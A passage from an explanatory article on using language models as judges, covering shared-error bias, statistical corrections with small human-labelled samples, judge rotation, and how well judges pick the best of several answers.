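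Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this rise, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that a key marks as wrong. Strong models also make fewer careless mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option. Both studies predate the current models, so the trend may have changed.

Shared errors let wrong answers past a judge. Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model as the key for marking others. This gives a generator too much credit when both models make the same mistake and too little when only the generator is right, so

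inflation = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the generator gets right.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a generator on 60. Both are right on 55, only the judge on 25, only the generator on 5, and neither on 15. The judge marks the generator's answers correct when they match its own. If the two give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 questions they both miss, the judge marks 64 answers correct instead of 60. If they are closely related and match on nearly all 15, it marks about 70 correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and understated that of stronger models.

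Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when judges read written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 answering models, judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the answering models' accuracy.

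The partial correlation between similarity and acceptance was 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B as a judge and 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation also fell with size among the Qwen judges, but not between the two Gemma judges. A stronger judge may therefore be less swayed by similarity, though the correlations don't show that similarity caused the higher scores.

### Does a judge from another family help?

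A judge that wrote none of the candidate answers can't favour its own, and if it comes from a different family than the generators, it is less likely to favour models related to it. Preference leakage is harder to rule out because a small model may have been trained on the judge's answers even if another developer made it, and developers often don't disclose whose output they trained on.

Even apparently unrelated models can be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

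Choosing a judge from a different family does less to reduce shared errors in general. In the set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 14 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Family mattered more in the set of 349 open models, where sharing a company added about 7 points, sharing a base architecture added about 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

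A judge from another family is also a poor choice if it is much less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. If a related judge errs on 15% of the questions the generator got wrong, and 90% of those errors match the generator's, it accepts 13.5% of the wrong answers. An unrelated judge with the same error rate, but only 60% of its errors matching, accepts 9%. If the unrelated judge's error rate is 25% instead, it accepts 15%, more than the related judge.

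Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families. If a panel included all eight of their models and each ranked its own answer b places too high, self-preference would cancel out, because each answer would lose b/7 places on average from each of the other seven judges. But the bias varied substantially between judges, so the most biased models' answers would still gain an advantage. A generator with no related model on the panel would be at a disadvantage against those that had one.

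In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) say that a judge comparing models from different developers should come from a different family, but they acknowledge that the judge in their own chatbot tests belongs to the same family as one of the models compared.

A more direct approach is to have the candidate judges and the generator answer the same small set of questions with known answers. The developer can then count how many of the generator's wrong answers each judge also gave, and how many questions the generator got right but the judge got wrong. This compares the judges on the mistakes that matter and doesn't depend on what the judges' developers disclose, but it can't detect a preference for a familiar style.

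## Can a strong judge's scores be used to compare weaker models?

A strong judge's average scores can usually separate a good model from a much worse one. They are unreliable when the models are close in quality, because the judge may be more lenient with one than the other. Scoring more answers doesn't correct this bias, but human labels on a small sample of each model's answers can, and a strong judge reduces the number of labels a developer needs.

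### How judging errors change a model's score

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, define judge bias as the average gap between the score a judge gives a model and the model's true score. Let b be the true score (the share of the model's answers that are correct), and let p and q be the judge's TPR and TNR on those answers. Accepting wrong answers raises the score and rejecting correct ones lowers it, so

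judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, so p and q are both 0.9. If one model gets 30 of 100 questions right, the judge accepts 27 of its 30 correct answers and 7 of its 70 wrong ones, and the model scores 34%. If a second model gets 80 right, the judge accepts 72 of its 80 correct answers and 2 of its 20 wrong ones, and the model scores 74%. The first model gains 4 points and the second loses 6, so the true gap of 50 points shrinks to 40.

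This distortion is fairly harmless if the judge has the same TPR (p) and TNR (q) for both models. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by p + q − 1, so the better model stays ahead as long as p + q is greater than 1. However, the developer needs more answers to detect the smaller gap.

A judge's true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers it rejects, tends to be lower for strong generators. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had a TNR of 68% on one generator's answers and 17% on a stronger one's. Suppose both generators are right half the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from each. The first would score 63.5% and the second 89%, a difference of more than 25 points even though they are equally accurate.

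### Why high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the reference labels on a share r of a model's answers can still overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy by 1 − r, if all its errors are of one type. Suppose the judge agrees with the labels on 90% of answers from each of two models. The first model is right 70% of the time, and the judge errs only by accepting wrong answers, so it gives the model 80%. The second is right 75% of the time, and the judge errs only by rejecting correct answers, so it gives the model 65%, which puts the better model 15 points behind.

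If we know only the judge's agreement rate, r, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. To be certain of ranking two models correctly when they are 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of them.

A judge can even reverse the order of models that are better than itself. Suppose it answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 70 right, and uses its own answers as the key. Models A and B both get those 70 right, and of the other 30, A gets 10 right and B gets 20. The key is wrong on those 30 questions, so a model earns points on them only by answering incorrectly. A's 20 wrong answers bring its score to 90%, while B's 10 bring its score to 80%, even though B is more accurate.

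Real models don't overlap this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, yet using its answers as the answer key badly scrambled the order of the ten leading models of mid-2024. When they simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, the order hardly changed, because the mistakes affected all models equally.

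Strong judges are free of some biases that affect cheap ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that cheap judges strongly favoured longer answers, while frontier judges did not. But strong judges can still have other biases, and high agreement doesn't justify ignoring them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges comparing equally good systems. A standard significance test should report a difference in about 5% of such cases, but with one judge whose κ was 0.81, it did so in about 37%. For scores on a rating scale, false findings were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias can look statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

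### Do current judges rank models correctly?

A judge's errors on single answers can partly cancel out when its scores are averaged. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges in its maths tests consistently identified which of two models was better at a task, but it advises against relying fully on their individual verdicts.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested more recent judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote from the person who had asked the question. The votes covered nine models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Five judges chose between the same pairs of answers, and Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking of the nine models with the voters' ranking. For the 23 pairs of models in which the voters had a clear favourite, they also drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair to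 see whether the judge would reliably favour the same model as the voters.

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (κ) | Pairs ranked differently from voters (of 36) | Pairs where the judge didn't reliably pick the voters' favourite (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 8 |
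| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 16 |

The two best judges agreed with individual votes only slightly more often than expected by chance, but they ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did. For 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to rank the two models, while eight of the pairs took 50 or more human votes. A judge's verdicts can be less noisy than individual votes when its preferences match the voters' overall preferences.

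The larger Claude models matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. As on MT-Bench, the votes record preference, and a larger model may give more weight to correctness. Luna's poor result may be due to running with reasoning turned off, although Haiku also ran without reasoning.

Agreement from a second judge was a weak check. Flash-Lite and Haiku come from different companies, but both reached the same wrong conclusion on one pair. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree removed all but one of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left conclusions for only eight of the 23 pairs.

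### Correcting the scores with a small labelled sample

A developer can measure a judge's bias towards a model on a few labelled answers and subtract it from the model's score. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Dorner and colleagues apply to judges. Suppose a model has answered 10,200 questions:

1. A person labels 200 of the answers, chosen at random, and accepts 158 of them (79%).
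2. The judge scores the same 200 answers without seeing the labels and accepts 146 (73%). Its scores are therefore 6 points too low on this sample.
3. The judge scores the other 10,000 answers and accepts 74%.
4. The developer adds the 6 points to the 74%, which gives an estimate of 80%.

The same sum can be written as 79% + (74% − 73%). The judge accepted slightly fewer answers in the labelled sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample was a little harder than average, so the estimate rises by a point. The judge's scores affect only this adjustment, and the judge's average bias cancels out in the subtraction.

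If the judge is poor, the adjustment may be mostly noise. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives it a weight λ:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score elsewhere − judge's score on the sample).

With λ = 0, the developer ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the labels. For a model with a true score of 80% and a judge with p = q = 0.9, the best λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 79.7%. The standard error falls from 2.8 points with the labels alone to 2.0 points, about the same as with 420 labels and no judge.

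The labelled answers have to be a random sample. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model and warns against using the same labels to improve the judge's prompt. A judge tuned on those answers will make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest, so the correction to its scores will be too small.

### How many labels does a judge save?

Even with unlimited judge scores, there is a ceiling on what they can add. They multiply the value of the human labels by at most

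1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (m(1 − m)).

Here m is the score the judge gives the model, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using only these accept-or-reject scores can do better.

The paper's main theorem covers a judge whose agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model it judges. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding the judge's scores helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels.

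Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 90 of the 100 answers. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes are rejections of correct ones, so only half of its 20 rejections are right. Even then, each ground-truth label combined with the judge's verdicts is only as useful as 1.8 labels without them.

A judge stronger than the model can exceed this limit. The table applies the formula to two judges, one of which makes half as many errors as the other.

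| Model's true score | Ceiling with p = q = 0.9 | Ceiling with p = q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times the labels | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

Halving the judge's errors nearly doubles the ceiling for a model that is right half the time, but adds much less for one that is right 95% of the time. A strong judge can therefore help most when the model is fairly weak. Dorner and colleagues also prove that if a model is right at least half the time and the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the ceiling can't exceed 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at most quadruple the value of the labels, and the table shows that the real gain may be much smaller.

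These figures are also based on a judge that is equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. With the uneven rates from the earlier example (a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.68), the ceiling is about 1.7 for a weak generator that is right half the time. For a stronger generator that is right 80% of the time, with a TNR of 0.17, the ceiling is 1.03. Although that judge would agree with the labels on 79% of the strong generator's answers, using it would save almost no labelling.

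Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier and rarely found gains above two. On MMLU, gains exceeded two only when the flagship models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's gain stayed below two even when it judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's gain came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities raised gains a little, and Llama 3.1 405B's gain then slightly exceeded two when it judged Llama 3 70B.

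Today's best judges would probably save more labels on models as weak as those, but not necessarily on models from their own generation. On MMLU, the judges also answered each question themselves instead of reading the other model's reasoning. When checking an answer is much easier than producing one, a judge can be more accurate than the model it judges without being better at the task, in which case the theorem's limit of two doesn't apply.

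Arawjo gives a version of the formula for a limited number of judge scores. If a person labels n of N answers and the judge scores all of them, the labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

In simulations with 1,000 judge scores, using the scores was as good as having about 1.5 times as many human labels when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many when it was 0.6. When ρ² was below 0.2, the gain was so small that Arawjo advises using the human labels alone.

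### Can several models share one correction?

PPI needs new labels for every model. A cheaper method is to measure the judge's TPR and TNR once and use them to correct the scores of all the models. Rearranging the formula for judge bias gives

true score = (m + q − 1) / (p + q − 1).

For a measured score of 74% and p = q = 0.9, this gives (0.74 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 80%. The formula comes from medical testing, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges. With enough judge scores, it can be more precise than using the same labels to estimate the model's accuracy directly.

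Sharing the correction is safe only if the judge has the same error rates for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when the rates differ. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged their reasoning with the final answer letter removed. The shared correction used labels on Qwen's answers only. The separate corrections used PPI++ with the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

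| Subject and judge | True lead | Judge's raw scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

Both judges put the wrong model ahead in biology, and the shared correction made the error much worse. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw scores were biased against Gemma. When two models share a correction, the formula assumes that judging errors have shrunk the raw gap between them and divides that gap by J = p + q − 1. This also magnifies any bias in the raw scores, and the effect grows as J gets smaller. For Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, J was 0.38, so the correction turned a raw gap of −12.7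 into about −33.

The 95% confidence intervals did not reveal the problem. In all four rows, the intervals for both the raw scores and the shared correction lay entirely below zero. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. In biology this would have exposed the problem, since the two J values were far apart. In maths the values weren't clearly different, yet the shared correction still turned a near tie into a clear win for Qwen. A developer comparing models that perform similarly needs labels for both.

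The separate corrections removed most of the error in maths. In biology they favoured the better model but made its lead about three times too large, and doubling the number of labels barely helped. Mistral Large's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so its verdicts on them contained almost no information. With a judge this poor, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution.

### Getting more from a few labels

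With very few labels, estimates of the judge's TPR and TNR are unreliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by ruling out implausible error rates. For example, if the judge catches 18 of the 20 wrong answers in a labelled sample, a 75% interval for its TNR runs from about 0.78 to 0.94. The method calculates a similar interval for the TPR, then searches for the model score, TPR and TNR that best fit all the human labels and judge verdicts together, keeping both rates within their intervals.

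The limits can introduce a small bias if the true rates lie outside them, but they make the estimate less variable. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating the rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. With enough labels, a method without limits should do better, because its estimates approach the true score, while any bias from badly chosen limits remains.

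### Rotating judges

A developer with no labels can at least avoid depending on one judge. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating several judges through the questions: the first judge scores the answers to the first question, the second judge scores the answers to the next, and so on. Each answer still needs only one verdict, so this costs about as much as using a single judge if the judges are priced the same.

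They tested this with five models that judged one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. They treated each score as a sum of the model's average across all five judges, the difficulty of the question, random variation in the answer, the judge's tendency to score this model high or low, and leftover noise. If one judge scores one answer to each of n questions, the variance of the model's average score is

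(σ²_question + σ²_answer + σ²_noise)/n + σ²_judge.

Adding questions reduces only the first part of the variance. For GPT-5.2's score, that part was 0.016, while the part from the choice of judge was 0.339, about 95% of the total.

The researchers then repeatedly simulated small evaluations with five verdicts per question and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed 51% of the time with a single judge, 33% with a judge picked at random for each answer, and 20% with rotating judges. With 50 verdicts per question, rotation almost always gave the panel's winner, while a single judge still gave a different one about half the time. On a benchmark of mental health conversations, a single judge gave a different winner in 20% of simulations, and either rotating the judges or picking them at random eliminated these mismatches.

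These judges were harsher with some models than with others, which can change the ranking in a way that uniform harshness would not. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the small Qwen 2.5 7B more than a point below the panel's average, but were less harsh with each other. Qwen gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, and put itself level with Gemini 3 Flash at the top, while Claude's scores ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. The stronger judges were much better at separating weak models from strong ones, but they disagreed about which of the strong ones was best.

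Zhu and colleagues use the panel's average as their reference, so their results measure how closely rotation matches the panel, including any bias its members share. Rotation also gives a poor judge as many questions as a good one. In the Chatbot Arena test, a majority vote of the five judges ranked four pairs of models differently from the voters, while Haiku and Flash-Lite, each judging alone, differed from the voters on two.

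## Can a strong judge pick the best of several answers?

A strong judge usually does better than picking an answer at random, but it can miss most of the possible gain when the answers are similar in quality. Choosing an answer is harder than comparing models by their average scores, because averaging over thousands of answers can cancel out some of the judge's errors, while best-of-N selection depends on how the judge ranks a handful of answers to one question. A judge can also look accurate because it gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, even if it can't identify the best answer to a given question.

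### Easy questions and good answers

The table shows made-up scores out of 100 for four answers to an easy question and four answers to a hard one.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question: reference score | 95 | 85 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| Easy question: judge's score | 85 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 86 |
| Hard question: reference score | 45 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
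| Hard question: judge's score | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Across all eight answers, the judge's scores correlate at 0.96 with the reference scores, because it scores every answer to the easy question far above every answer to the hard one. But its scores are useless for picking the best answer to either question. On the easy question it picks answer 2, which is average, and on the hard question it has to pick at random.

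Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures this with recovery, the share of the gain from perfect selection that a judge captures. Let J be the average reference score of the answers the judge picks, R the average for answers picked at random, and B the average for the best answer to each question. Then

recovery = (J − R)/(B − R).

In the example, B is 70 and J and R are both 60, so recovery is zero. If the judge swapped its scores for the first two answers to the easy question, J would rise to 65 and recovery to 50%, but the correlation would rise only from 0.96 to 0.97.

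The within-prompt correlation is a better guide. To calculate it, a developer takes the answers to each prompt (the user's question or request), subtracts their average score from each answer's score, and then correlates the differences. In the example, this correlation is zero.

### GPT-5 and 5,000 prompts

Landesberg tested GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without explaining its score. The reference scores came from an existing dataset.

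GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking, and achieved 21% of the gain over random picking that a perfect judge would have achieved. Other figures in the paper imply that a random pick scored about 76 out of 100, GPT-5's pick 78 and the best answer 85.

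The overall correlation mixes agreement about prompts with agreement about answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so

overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within,

where r_prompts is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages. With r_within at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. Nearly all of the 0.47 therefore comes from GPT-5 recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. A judge that knew each prompt's average reference score and gave it to all four answers would have an overall correlation of 0.9 and a recovery of zero.

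Developers correct a judge's scores when they compare models, but this doesn't help the judge pick the best answer, because rescaling every score in the same way leaves the answers in the same order. When Landesberg rescaled the scores of five other judges to fit the reference scores better, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better at selection than it is. The dataset included a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt. Including it among the candidates raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. Developers should therefore test a judge on candidates that are as similar to each other as the ones it will have to choose between.

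### Do stronger judges choose better?

Landesberg ran the five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The choice of judge matters, but a judge's general ability only roughly predicts how well it picks the best answer. The small, older GPT-4.1-mini recovered about twice as much here as GPT-5 did on the full set of prompts.

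For all five judges, recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg shows that the two are equal if there are no ties and both the answers' quality and the judge's errors are normally distributed. Real answers may not meet these assumptions. In a pilot with 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written under the same conditions. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2%. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but many real systems also choose among answers from a single model.

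Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only proxies for quality. A judge that favours the same kinds of answers as the reference scores will have high recovery whether or not users would prefer its choices, and this may partly explain GPT-5.2's lead. Low recovery is not limited to questions of taste, since recovery was about 30% on 512 maths problems where each answer was either right or wrong.

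### When several answers get the top score

GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. In a sample of 500 prompts, 99% had at least two answers tied for the top score, which left the final choice to chance.

Other judges' scores also cluster on a few values. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score about 15,400 answers in several formats. On a 0–100 scale, 75% to 99.6% of each judge's scores were multiples of five. The scale distinguished answers only about as well as one with 7 to 12 equally used levels. Two or more answers tied for the top score on 40% to 47% of prompts, and on 77% to 78% when judges could only accept or reject each answer. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen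 judges gave most solutions to research-level maths problems close to 10 out of 10, while gpt-oss judges used much more of the scale.

A finer scoring scale helps somewhat. When the judges in Gondara and colleagues' test used the 0–100 scale instead of accept-or-reject verdicts, they were about 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to pick an answer that GPT-4 had also ranked top.

Averaging several scores for each answer also breaks ties, but the benefit may be small. With five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29% in Landesberg's sample, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the two leading answers when they were close gave nearly the same accuracy (51.0%) with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20. Breaking a tie improves accuracy only if the judge has further information about which answer is better.

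### Comparing answers side by side

Pairwise judging can supply that information. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. Direct comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although the reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

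Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing between four, and the gain from pairwise judging disappeared in a stricter test with four answers. The judge compared every pair, which takes six comparisons per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 12% with pairwise judging and 26% with separate scores. GPT-5's recovery on 40 prompts was 69% and 80%, respectively. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens.

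These samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is so far above its 21% on the full set that the 40 prompts can't have been typical. In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, pairwise judging had a recovery of 51%, compared with 21% for separate scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. Pairwise judging looks promising for GPT-5, but a developer would need to test it with the number of candidates the system will use.

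Pairwise judging can fail because the judge prefers whichever answer comes first or last. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments in which each judge compared every pair of answers once, without swapping the order. On prompts with four candidates, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the last answer on the list 45% of the time, and Nemotron 3 Nano chose the first 68% of the time. Without this bias, both figures would have been close to 25%. DeepSeek picked one of GPT-4's top answers 54% of the time in the tournaments, compared with 61% when it scored each answer separately.

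A more careful kind of tournament has had better results. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran a knockout tournament among eight candidate answers. In each match, several judges compare two answers, each judge on one aspect such as logical soundness, and the answer with more votes advances. Each judge compares the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, its vote goes to one of the answers at random.

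One problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. One solution gave 8 because it fixed the position of the 7, and another correctly multiplied that count by the seven possible positions to get 56. Four of the five judges favoured the second solution, and the fifth, which was checking units, favoured neither.

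Guan and Du tested three generators on maths, exam questions and two chess tasks. The tournament beat majority voting, a trained scoring model and accept-or-reject verdicts in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and task. A general pairwise judge with the same budget did worse than the tournament, so judging separate aspects also helped. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, even when the generators were the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. A good procedure can therefore make a fairly weak judge useful for selection. However, choosing between eight answers takes 70 calls, because each comparison covers five aspects in both orders.

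### Closely matched answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harder similar answers are to judge. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions, each with two sets of six answers. One set comes from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the other set. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders. The table shows how often four of the judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the order changed.

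| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge on both sets, but the small Qwen3 4B was more consistent than GPT-5 Chat. People also found the similar answers harder to judge. When two people saw the same pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted 33% of the time for answers from one model and 14.5% of the time for answers from six models. Some of these pairs probably have no clear winner, and picking the "wrong" answer from those does little harm.

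SAGE measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are, not whether they are correct. But contradictory verdicts can't all be right, and judges that contradicted themselves more also tended to make more errors on 599 questions with known preferences (a rank correlation of 0.88).

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. They had a judge write one rubric, or list of criteria, for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. The number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that was inconsistent on 40% of pairs would still be inconsistent on about 34%.

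Panels of three models helped less. On the similar answers, a panel of strong models was inconsistent on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. A weaker panel reduced the figure from 41.5% to 40.0%. The gains were larger, up to 15%, on answers from different models, but those answers were easier to judge.

Having several copies of a model debate usually made its verdicts less consistent. For Qwen3 4B, inconsistency on the similar answers rose from 39% to 65%. Qwen3 30B was inconsistent on 52% of pairs with debate, compared with 41% when it explained its verdicts without debate and 65% when it gave verdicts with neither debate nor explanation.

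### Choosing between flawed research runs

Long outputs are also hard to judge because a single mistake is easy to miss among many sound steps. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on the work of AI agents that search for information and write reports with citations. The researchers copied an agent's run and added one flaw to the copy. In a report on dietary selenium, for example, they changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound.

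The judge scored each version separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that noticed no difference would get 0% rather than 50%. The best results were 46% for flaws in reasoning, 55% for flaws in tool use and 48% for flaws in the final report. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 53% of the tool-use flaws but only 19% of the reasoning flaws, while the open model gpt-oss-120B detected 46% of the reasoning flaws.

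Accuracy fell further when judges had to pick the original from a group with four to seven flawed versions. The drop was largest when judges read the full record of an agent's searches and reasoning, and smaller when they read only the final report. Some drop is unavoidable because the original has to beat every alternative. If a judge had an independent 90% chance of ranking it above each of five flawed versions, it would rank it first only 59% of the time. The versions also had different kinds of flaws, so a judge that overlooked just one kind could choose wrongly.

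In SAGE, judging one step or passage at a time helped much more than the rubrics and panels did. For reasoning flaws, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. On final reports, the gains were 17 and 24 points. However, in these tests the researchers singled out the altered step or passage for the judge to score. A developer who doesn't know where the flaw is has to check every passage, which takes more work and gives the judge more chances to penalise a sound one.

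Scoring reports on separate criteria instead of giving one overall score also helped, by up to 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect was mixed when judging the agents' reasoning, and some weaker judges did worse with the criteria.

### Passing on the hard choices

A developer could let the judge make the easy choices and send the rest to a person or a better judge. Sending on the prompts where the top two scores were closest hardly worked for GPT-5, because its top scores were nearly always tied. Landesberg simulated sending on a quarter of the prompts and replacing GPT-5's choice on those prompts with the best answer according to the reference scores. Choosing the prompts with the closest top scores captured only 5% of the possible improvement over choosing prompts at random. Asking GPT-5 for a range of plausible scores and sending on the prompts with the widest ranges captured 26%.

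To find out whether any of these methods works on a particular task, a developer needs reference scores for every candidate answer on a sample of prompts. The judge's own scores can't replace them, because it tends to select answers it has overrated. The sample also has to be fairly large. Landesberg had reference scores for about 500 of the 5,000 prompts and estimated GPT-5's recovery at 23%, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from 17% to 29%.

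## Does combining the answers beat choosing one?

Combining answers helps most on long, open-ended tasks, where different candidates get different parts right. On questions with one short answer, the synthesiser often just chooses one of the candidates' answers. A synthesis usually beats a typical candidate's answer, but it may be little or no better than what the best model involved would produce alone, and it costs more.

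### How synthesis works

The simplest method is to put the question and all the candidate answers into one prompt and ask a model to write a better answer, as in the coat example.

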